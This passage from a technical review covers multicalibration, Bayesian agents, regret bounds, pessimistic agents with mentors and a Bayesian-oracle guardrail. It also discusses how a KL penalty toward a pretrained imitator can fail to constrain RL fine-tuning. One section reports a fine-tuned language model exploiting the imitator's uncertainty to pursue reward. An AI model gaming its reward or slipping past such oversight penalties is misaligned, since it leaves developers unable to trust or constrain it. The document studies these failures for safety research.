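On the medical survey, the differences are within the variation between runs. Networks trained on tables were usually about as multicalibrated as the algorithms could make them, although corrections reduced the error by 0.03 to 0.07 on a set of mortgage applications. An error of 0.086 still means that predictions in the worst group are off by almost nine percentage points, though some of that may be chance in a small group.

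On images and text, correction helped in five of six cases. The largest gain was for a vision transformer, whose worst-group error fell from 0.07 to 0.02. So a modest addition to these larger networks could still lower their loss. But correction needs data that the network didn't train on, which lowered the ResNet-56's accuracy from 86.7 to 84.8 per cent.

*MCGrad* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) describes a correction method that Meta uses on hundreds of models. The method takes the input features and the model's current prediction, rather than a list of groups, and fits decision trees that lower the log-loss. It repeats this until the loss on held-out data stops falling. It improved log-loss for 88.7 per cent of 120 production models, with a median reduction of 1.4 per cent. In live tests, it did better than Platt scaling, which ignores groups, on 24 of 27 models.

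All 27 of those models were boosted decision trees, so the live tests provide no evidence about SGD. The wider results do suggest that models in commercial use could often be improved easily. Tax and colleagues also disagree with Hansen and colleagues, who found that isotonic regression often did about as well as multicalibration. On 11 public datasets, MCGrad reduced a measure of multicalibration error by 56 per cent on average, and isotonic regression reduced it by 10 per cent. Dataset size may explain part of the disagreement. MCGrad's improvement was only 2.8 per cent on the same medical survey, with about 11,000 people, but 93 per cent on an employment dataset of 3.2 million. Haimovich, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting*, proved that the error on the training data shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number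 of rounds. They also found that the method still has to stop early to avoid overfitting.

For language models, one natural way to group questions is by language. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) found that LLaMA3 was calibrated only in English, while Aya, a model designed for many languages, was overconfident in all of them. Reading confidence from intermediate layers improved calibration for every model tested.

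### More tests, more data

A richer family of tests gives a stronger guarantee but needs more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' bound on the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. Going from a million groups to a billion multiplies the bound by 1.5, but halving the tolerance multiplies it by 45. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proved that the number of examples needed for an average error of ε grows like 1/ε³, if the number of groups grows as a small power of 1/ε. Plain calibration needs only about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms, multicalibration needs a million examples and plain calibration needs 10,000.

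In *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026), the number of groups adds a separate term, ln(number of groups)/ε², to the number of examples needed. A billion groups would add about 200,000 examples to the million. If there were a group for every set that a network with 100 32-bit weights could pick out, the term would be about 22 million.

Small groups get little protection. A limit of 0.02 on the gap allows an average error of 0.2 in a group that makes up 10 per cent of the population, and any error in a group below 2 per cent. No family of groups fixed in advance can cover everything, because, as Hansen and colleagues point out, we can nearly always construct a group on which an imperfect predictor fails, such as the cases it gets wrong.

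These guarantees apply to data from the same source as the sample, but a well-chosen family of tests can extend them to some other populations. Suppose a new population contains the same kinds of cases in different proportions, so that case x is w(x) times as common as before, and w is never above 10. The average error in the new population is then the average of w(x) × (y − f(x)) in the old one. If w/10 is one of the tests, this is at most 10γ. The argument fails if the outcome depends on the input differently in the new population, or if the new cases never occurred in the old one. Tax and colleagues warn that their safeguards may not be enough when conditions change after training.

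Changing language is a shift of this second kind. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested a model that sorts users' requests by intent, using the same 2,000 requests in 52 language versions. Training on Portuguese examples raised its accuracy in every version, by 14.9 to 30.5 points, but in Amharic it was still 40.2 points behind. The model's confidence guarantee set a minimum accuracy for the answers it accepted, which it met by only about one point in the language used for calibration. Reweighting Portuguese sentences can't produce Amharic ones, so tests on the Portuguese sample can't ensure that the guarantee holds in Amharic.

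## Guarantees for ideal Bayesian agents and for trained agents

So far, most of the data have not depended on what the learner did. A weather forecaster, for example, finds out whether it rained regardless of the forecast. An agent sees only the results of the actions it takes, so a mistake can keep it from collecting the data that would correct it.

The simplest example is a bandit problem with two slot machines. Suppose a Bayesian agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses, both partly wrong:

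| | Machine A pays out | Machine B pays out |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 30% | 80% |
| Truth | 50% | 80% |

The agent uses posterior sampling: before each play it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and picks the machine that pays best under it. When it draws hypothesis 1, it plays A, and each play favours hypothesis 1 by 0.087 nats on average. When it draws hypothesis 2, it plays B, and each play favours hypothesis 2 by 0.83 nats on average. The agent therefore tends to collect evidence for whichever hypothesis is ahead. In some runs it settles on A for good and wins 0.5 per play instead of 0.8, although hypothesis 1 is exactly right about A, the only machine it still plays. Which hypothesis is best in class depends on how the agent behaves.

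### When one hypothesis is true

Prediction has a strong guarantee if the truth is in the class. Solomonoff induction is a Bayesian mixture over all computer programs, in which a program of ℓ bits has prior weight 2^(−ℓ). Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, restate the bound that Ray Solomonoff proved for it. If a computable process μ generates the sequence, then

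expected total of (mixture's probability − true probability)² ≤ K(μ) ln 2

The total runs over all steps and all possible next symbols, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program for μ. This follows from the mixture bound, because the squared differences at each step sum to at most the KL divergence. If the symbols are binary and the program has 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. The mixture's predicted probabilities are then off by more than 0.1 on at most about 35,000 steps on average, however long the sequence is. No computer can calculate this mixture exactly.

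Marcus Hutter later built a theory of ideal agents on Solomonoff's predictor. The prediction bound still covers the results of actions the agent takes, but not the results of actions it avoids. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, point out that regret bounds are impossible in general environments because of traps. Suppose one of two doors leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to no reward ever again. If nothing indicates which door is which, every agent loses half of all future reward on average.

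Regret bounds for agents therefore assume that mistakes don't last, usually because the environment restarts. Regret here means the expected reward of the best policy for the true environment minus the agent's expected reward. Goo and Hong (2026), in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning*, study environments with S states, A actions and K episodes of H steps each. Before each episode, the agent draws an environment from its posterior, computes the best policy for it, and follows that policy until the restart. If the true environment is a random draw from the agent's prior, the expected regret is at most

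C√(SAH³K) + CS²AH²

times logarithmic factors, where C is a constant and each reward lies between 0 and 1. With 10 states, 4 actions and 10 steps, and ignoring C and the logarithms, the regret after a million episodes is about 240,000, or 2.4 per cent of the largest possible reward. After 100 million episodes, it is 0.2 per cent. An early bound by Osband, Russo and Van Roy, in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling* (2013), was about √(SH) times larger than the best possible for its setting, a factor of 10 in this example.

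The proof uses the fact that, given the agent's past, the true environment and the sampled one have the same distribution, so their best achievable rewards are equal on average. The expected regret of an episode is therefore the average amount by which the policy's reward in the sampled environment exceeds its reward in the true one. This difference is a prediction error about states the agent is about to visit, and visiting them reduces it. The argument fails for the slot machines because neither hypothesis is true. An agent that is certain of hypothesis 1 expects 0.5 per play and gets 0.5, so it has a regret of 0.3 even though it makes no prediction error.

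The bound also applies only to regret averaged over the prior. If the true environment has a prior weight of 0.001, the theorem guarantees only that regret there is at most 1,000 times the bound. The same weight adds at most ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, to a forecaster's total log loss.

### Pessimism and bounds on harm

Cohen and Hutter designed an agent to avoid traps without being told what they are. The agent takes the most probable environments until they cover a share β of its posterior, and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward in the worst of them. It can also ask a mentor, such as a human, to choose an action. Let E be an event that has never happened, and let μ_E be an environment that matches the true one until E happens and pays nothing afterwards. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time, except when the mentor chooses the action, is at least

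1 − (1 − β) / (prior weight of μ_E)

Until E happens, no data can distinguish μ_E from the true environment, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays constant. The posterior weight of the true environment rarely falls far below its prior weight. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E therefore stays among the environments the agent considers, and an action that causes E has no value in μ_E.

If μ_E has a prior weight of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1 per cent requires β to be 0.99999999. Watching the mentor first can raise the posterior weight of the true environment, but not the ratio between that weight and μ_E's. Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less often, but they give no rate. They assume that the true environment is in the class, and the agent is tractable only for very simple classes.

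*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar argument for a guardrail that blocks another agent's risky actions. The guardrail ranks theories by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the total weight of that theory and those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of harm never exceeds the highest estimate among the theories kept.

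The guardrail was tested on ten slot machines that explode, ending the episode, if the payout is too high. The agent had 1,024 equally likely theories, so a 95 per cent guarantee would need α below about 0.00005. With α near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions were rare but the agent earned little. With α near 1, it rarely intervened, and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it was not consistently better than a guardrail without the guarantee, which used the posterior's average estimate of harm.

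### When the model is slightly wrong

A slightly wrong model makes a forecaster's predictions slightly worse, but it can cause an agent to lose much more. Suppose there are a million slot machines, and we describe each one by a random direction in a space of 10,000 dimensions. One machine pays 1 and the rest pay 0. A linear model whose weights are the winning machine's direction predicts 1 for that machine. For every other machine, it almost certainly predicts between −0.08 and 0.08, because random directions in so many dimensions are nearly perpendicular.

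The linear model is therefore never wrong by more than 0.08, but this doesn't help the learner find the winning machine. Every losing machine pays 0, so the learner has to try about half a million machines on average. Until it succeeds, it loses 1 per play, more than 12 times the model's maximum error. With a million dimensions, the same reward could be just as hard to find even if the model were never wrong by more than 0.008.

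In general, a model error of ε can hide a reward of about ε√d from a learner with d features, ignoring logarithmic factors. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz showed in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (2019) that efficient learning becomes possible if we accept a loss of this size. According to *Does Sparsity Help in Learning Misspecified Linear Bandits?* (2023), their result for reinforcement learning with a simulator is that a number of samples polynomial in d and 1/ε is enough to find a policy within a constant times ε√d of the best. With ε = 0.01 and 10,000 features, ε√d is 1, so the result may guarantee nothing if rewards lie between 0 and 1.

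### Hypotheses that are only partly specified

When an agent's model is wrong, the usual approach is to try to do nearly as well as the best policy in a class, whatever the environment. According to *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026), this works for bandits with few policies. But the regret grows as the square root of the number of policies, and the approach generally fails for infinite classes.

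Vanessa Kosoy's alternative, part of a programme called infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe the environment only partly. Each hypothesis assigns to every action a set of possible outcome distributions, and an adversary may choose any of them in each round. The value of an action is its expected reward under the worst distribution in the set. Regret is then

T × (value of the best action under the true hypothesis) − expected total reward

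where T is the number of rounds. The class must still contain a true hypothesis, but that hypothesis can leave most of the environment open. In the example with two slot machines, it could be that B pays out at least 70 per cent of the time, with nothing assumed about A. A learner whose regret grows more slowly than T must then average nearly 0.7 per play, so it can't settle on A. The benchmark is weaker than the usual one, though. If the true hypothesis were only that B pays out at least 55 per cent of the time, an average of 0.55 would satisfy the guarantee.

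Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) shows that regret grows like √T for a large family of such problems, but does not guarantee that the learner's computations are feasible. Kosoy and Pathak guarantee this for a special case, where actions and outcomes are points in balls and each hypothesis is a set of linear equations for the average outcome. The solution sets of these equations also must not be nearly tangent to the outcome ball.

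A simple version of their learner plays each action for a block of rounds and keeps a region of the action-outcome combinations it has seen. If the region contains no outcome for some action, the learner tries that action. Otherwise it picks the action with the best worst case. When a block's average outcome falls outside the region, the learner enlarges the region to include it. This version's regret grows like T^(2/3). A refined version runs in polynomial time and has regret that grows like √T, up to logarithmic factors. Several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so they probably have no efficient solution. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) develops a general measure of difficulty for partly specified problems, which weighs the regret a learner risks against the information it gains.

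### From the proofs to trained agents

A trained agent inherits these guarantees only if it meets their assumptions:

- The true environment, or a true partial description of it, has positive prior weight.
- The agent's beliefs follow the posterior.
- Its actions are optimal for those beliefs.
- Its exploration can't do lasting damage.

**Prior weight.** Cohen and Hutter's class can include every computable environment, which makes it nearly harmless to assume that the prior gives weight to the true environment, but makes the computation intractable. For practical classes, other agents make this assumption especially hard to satisfy. Suppose two players consider the same set of strategies for their opponent. A strategy that does well against everything in the set may lie outside it, so if both players learn well, at least one may face a strategy it never considered. Kosoy and Pathak describe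 this "grain of truth" problem as still open.

**Beliefs.** Van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, tested approximate posteriors in deep Q-learning, where a network learns to predict the future reward of each action. They sampled networks from the posterior and let each one choose actions for a while. On four small video games, lower posterior temperatures led to better play, even in the game they had used to tune the agent at temperature 1. An ensemble of networks at temperature 0 also did better on a test of exploration. They didn't use data augmentation, which accounted for much of the benefit of cold posteriors in image classification.

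Both the prior and the error model behind the posterior were wrong. Trained weights had more extreme values than the usual Gaussian prior implies, and prediction errors were neither Gaussian nor logistic in any of the 19 environments tested. A Laplace prior, which has heavier tails, improved play at temperature 1. A prior fitted to networks trained on other games nearly closed the gap between temperatures 1 and 0 in three of the four games. But replacing the Gaussian error model with one fitted to each game made play worse overall, probably because the fitted model's sharp peak made training harder. A more accurate Bayesian model can therefore produce a worse agent if it is harder to train with gradient descent.

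**Optimal actions.** The evidence for trained agents is strongest here. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks whose Bayes-optimal solutions they could compute. Each episode lasted 20 steps, with new probabilities drawn from a known prior. The trained networks were nearly indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal agents in their predictions and rewards.

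Mikulik and colleagues also compared the internal states of trained and Bayesian agents. They could work out the matching Bayesian state and its output from a trained network's state. The reverse often failed, probably because the networks kept unnecessary details. For example, a network that watches coin tosses may store their order, although a Bayesian needs only the number of heads and tails.

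Grau-Moya and colleagues tried the same approach for universal prediction. They trained networks on the outputs of random programs, limiting the programs' length and running time to make this feasible. In theory, the best predictor for such data approaches Solomonoff's mixture as the limits grow. They call it unrealistic to assume that a network can represent this predictor and that training finds it. In tests on sequences where each symbol depends on a varying number of earlier ones, their largest transformer and LSTM matched the optimal predictor. Large transformers trained on program outputs also did well on other tasks. As in Genewein and colleagues' experiments, the researchers chose the source of the data.

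*Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022) points out that imitating the Bayes-optimal agent also has a drawback, because such an agent acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew the odds. The paper's modified training methods made agents behave differently when they lacked this knowledge.

The theorems deal with dangerous exploration by assuming restarts or a mentor. Posterior sampling has no built-in safeguard against it, since an agent that gives 1 per cent weight to a hypothesis under which a dangerous action is best will try that action about 1 per cent of the time. Mikulik and colleagues, and van der Vaart and colleagues, ran their experiments in simulations where nothing was permanently lost, so their results don't test the theorems' assumption.

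### Staying close to a Bayesian imitator

Being Bayesian can also make an agent unsafe. Developers often fine-tune a language model by reinforcement learning with a penalty on its KL divergence from the pretrained model, which imitates human text. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this penalty may give little protection. If humans never take some action but the pretrained model gives it a probability of 1 per cent, an agent that takes it 1 per cent of the time can have zero divergence from the pretrained model and infinite divergence from the humans.

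Their main theorem assumes a Bayesian imitator that mixes all computable hypotheses, with more weight on shorter programs. For every hypothesis about human behaviour, the mixture contains another that is identical until some unprecedented event E, then switches to a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward. If describing the switch takes Δ extra bits, the second hypothesis has at least 2^(−Δ) times the prior weight of the first. The data can't change this ratio before E happens. An agent that makes the switch therefore has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the imitator over its whole lifetime. If Δ is 50, a KL limit of 0.1 bits per token would permit the switch within 500 tokens.

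More human data barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep happening. The construction is nearly the same as Cohen and Hutter's μ_E, in which an unprecedented event E ends all reward. A pessimistic agent is safe because it can't rule out μ_E, but the same kind of uncertainty makes an imitator unsafe, since it can't rule out that humans would behave differently after E.

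Cohen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Mixtral, then a nearly state-of-the-art language model. The pretrained model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the agent exploited this, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They add that the experiment didn't test the theorem's requirement that policies with nearly maximal reward be simple. As a remedy, they propose an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, but they had no practical way to test it.

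### Does the theory transfer?

Some researchers treat theorems about ideal Bayesians as a rough description of trained networks. Young and Witbrock (2024), in *Transformers As Approximations of Solomonoff Induction*, explore the hypothesis that transformers approximate Solomonoff's mixture better than any other existing method of sequence prediction. Cohen and colleagues reason similarly, but think experiments should check whether the theorems apply to trained networks.

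Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, defend a more cautious version for singular learning theory. They accept that most of its results concern Bayesian inference and that SGD doesn't necessarily find the most probable weights. But they report that it has been "a useful guide" in studies of how networks develop internal structure. Their main concern is that the posterior can prefer a simple but wrong solution to an accurate, complex one. With N examples, this happens roughly while

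N / ln N < (difference in learning coefficient) / (difference in loss)

If the simple solution's learning coefficient is 10 lower and its loss is 0.01 nats per example higher, the posterior puts more weight on it up to about 9,100 examples. If the simple solution isn't what the developers want, training might pass through it or stay there.

As evidence, they cite small transformers trained by SGD that first approached a solution with a low learning coefficient and later moved to one with a higher coefficient. The posterior would shift between solutions in the same order as data accumulate. The evidence is modest, because any learner that picks up simple patterns first would show this order. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe reinforcement learning as a challenge, because the agent helps to produce its own data. The formula assumes N independent examples, which an agent doesn't have.

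Kosoy and Pathak are more sceptical, and think existing learning theory is probably insufficient for aligning advanced AI because its standard guarantees fail when the environment contains agents as capable as the learner. They want new provable guarantees for such environments and efficient algorithms that achieve them. Van der Vaart and colleagues still expect Bayesian methods to work in deep reinforcement learning once researchers find better priors and likelihoods.

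Mikulik and colleagues' method for comparing agents could test some of these claims, because it works even if neither agent is Bayes-optimal. They note that the main difficulty is generating test runs that cover enough of the agent's possible experiences. For an agent that acts in the real world, those experiences include the unprecedented events that the safety theorems depend on.
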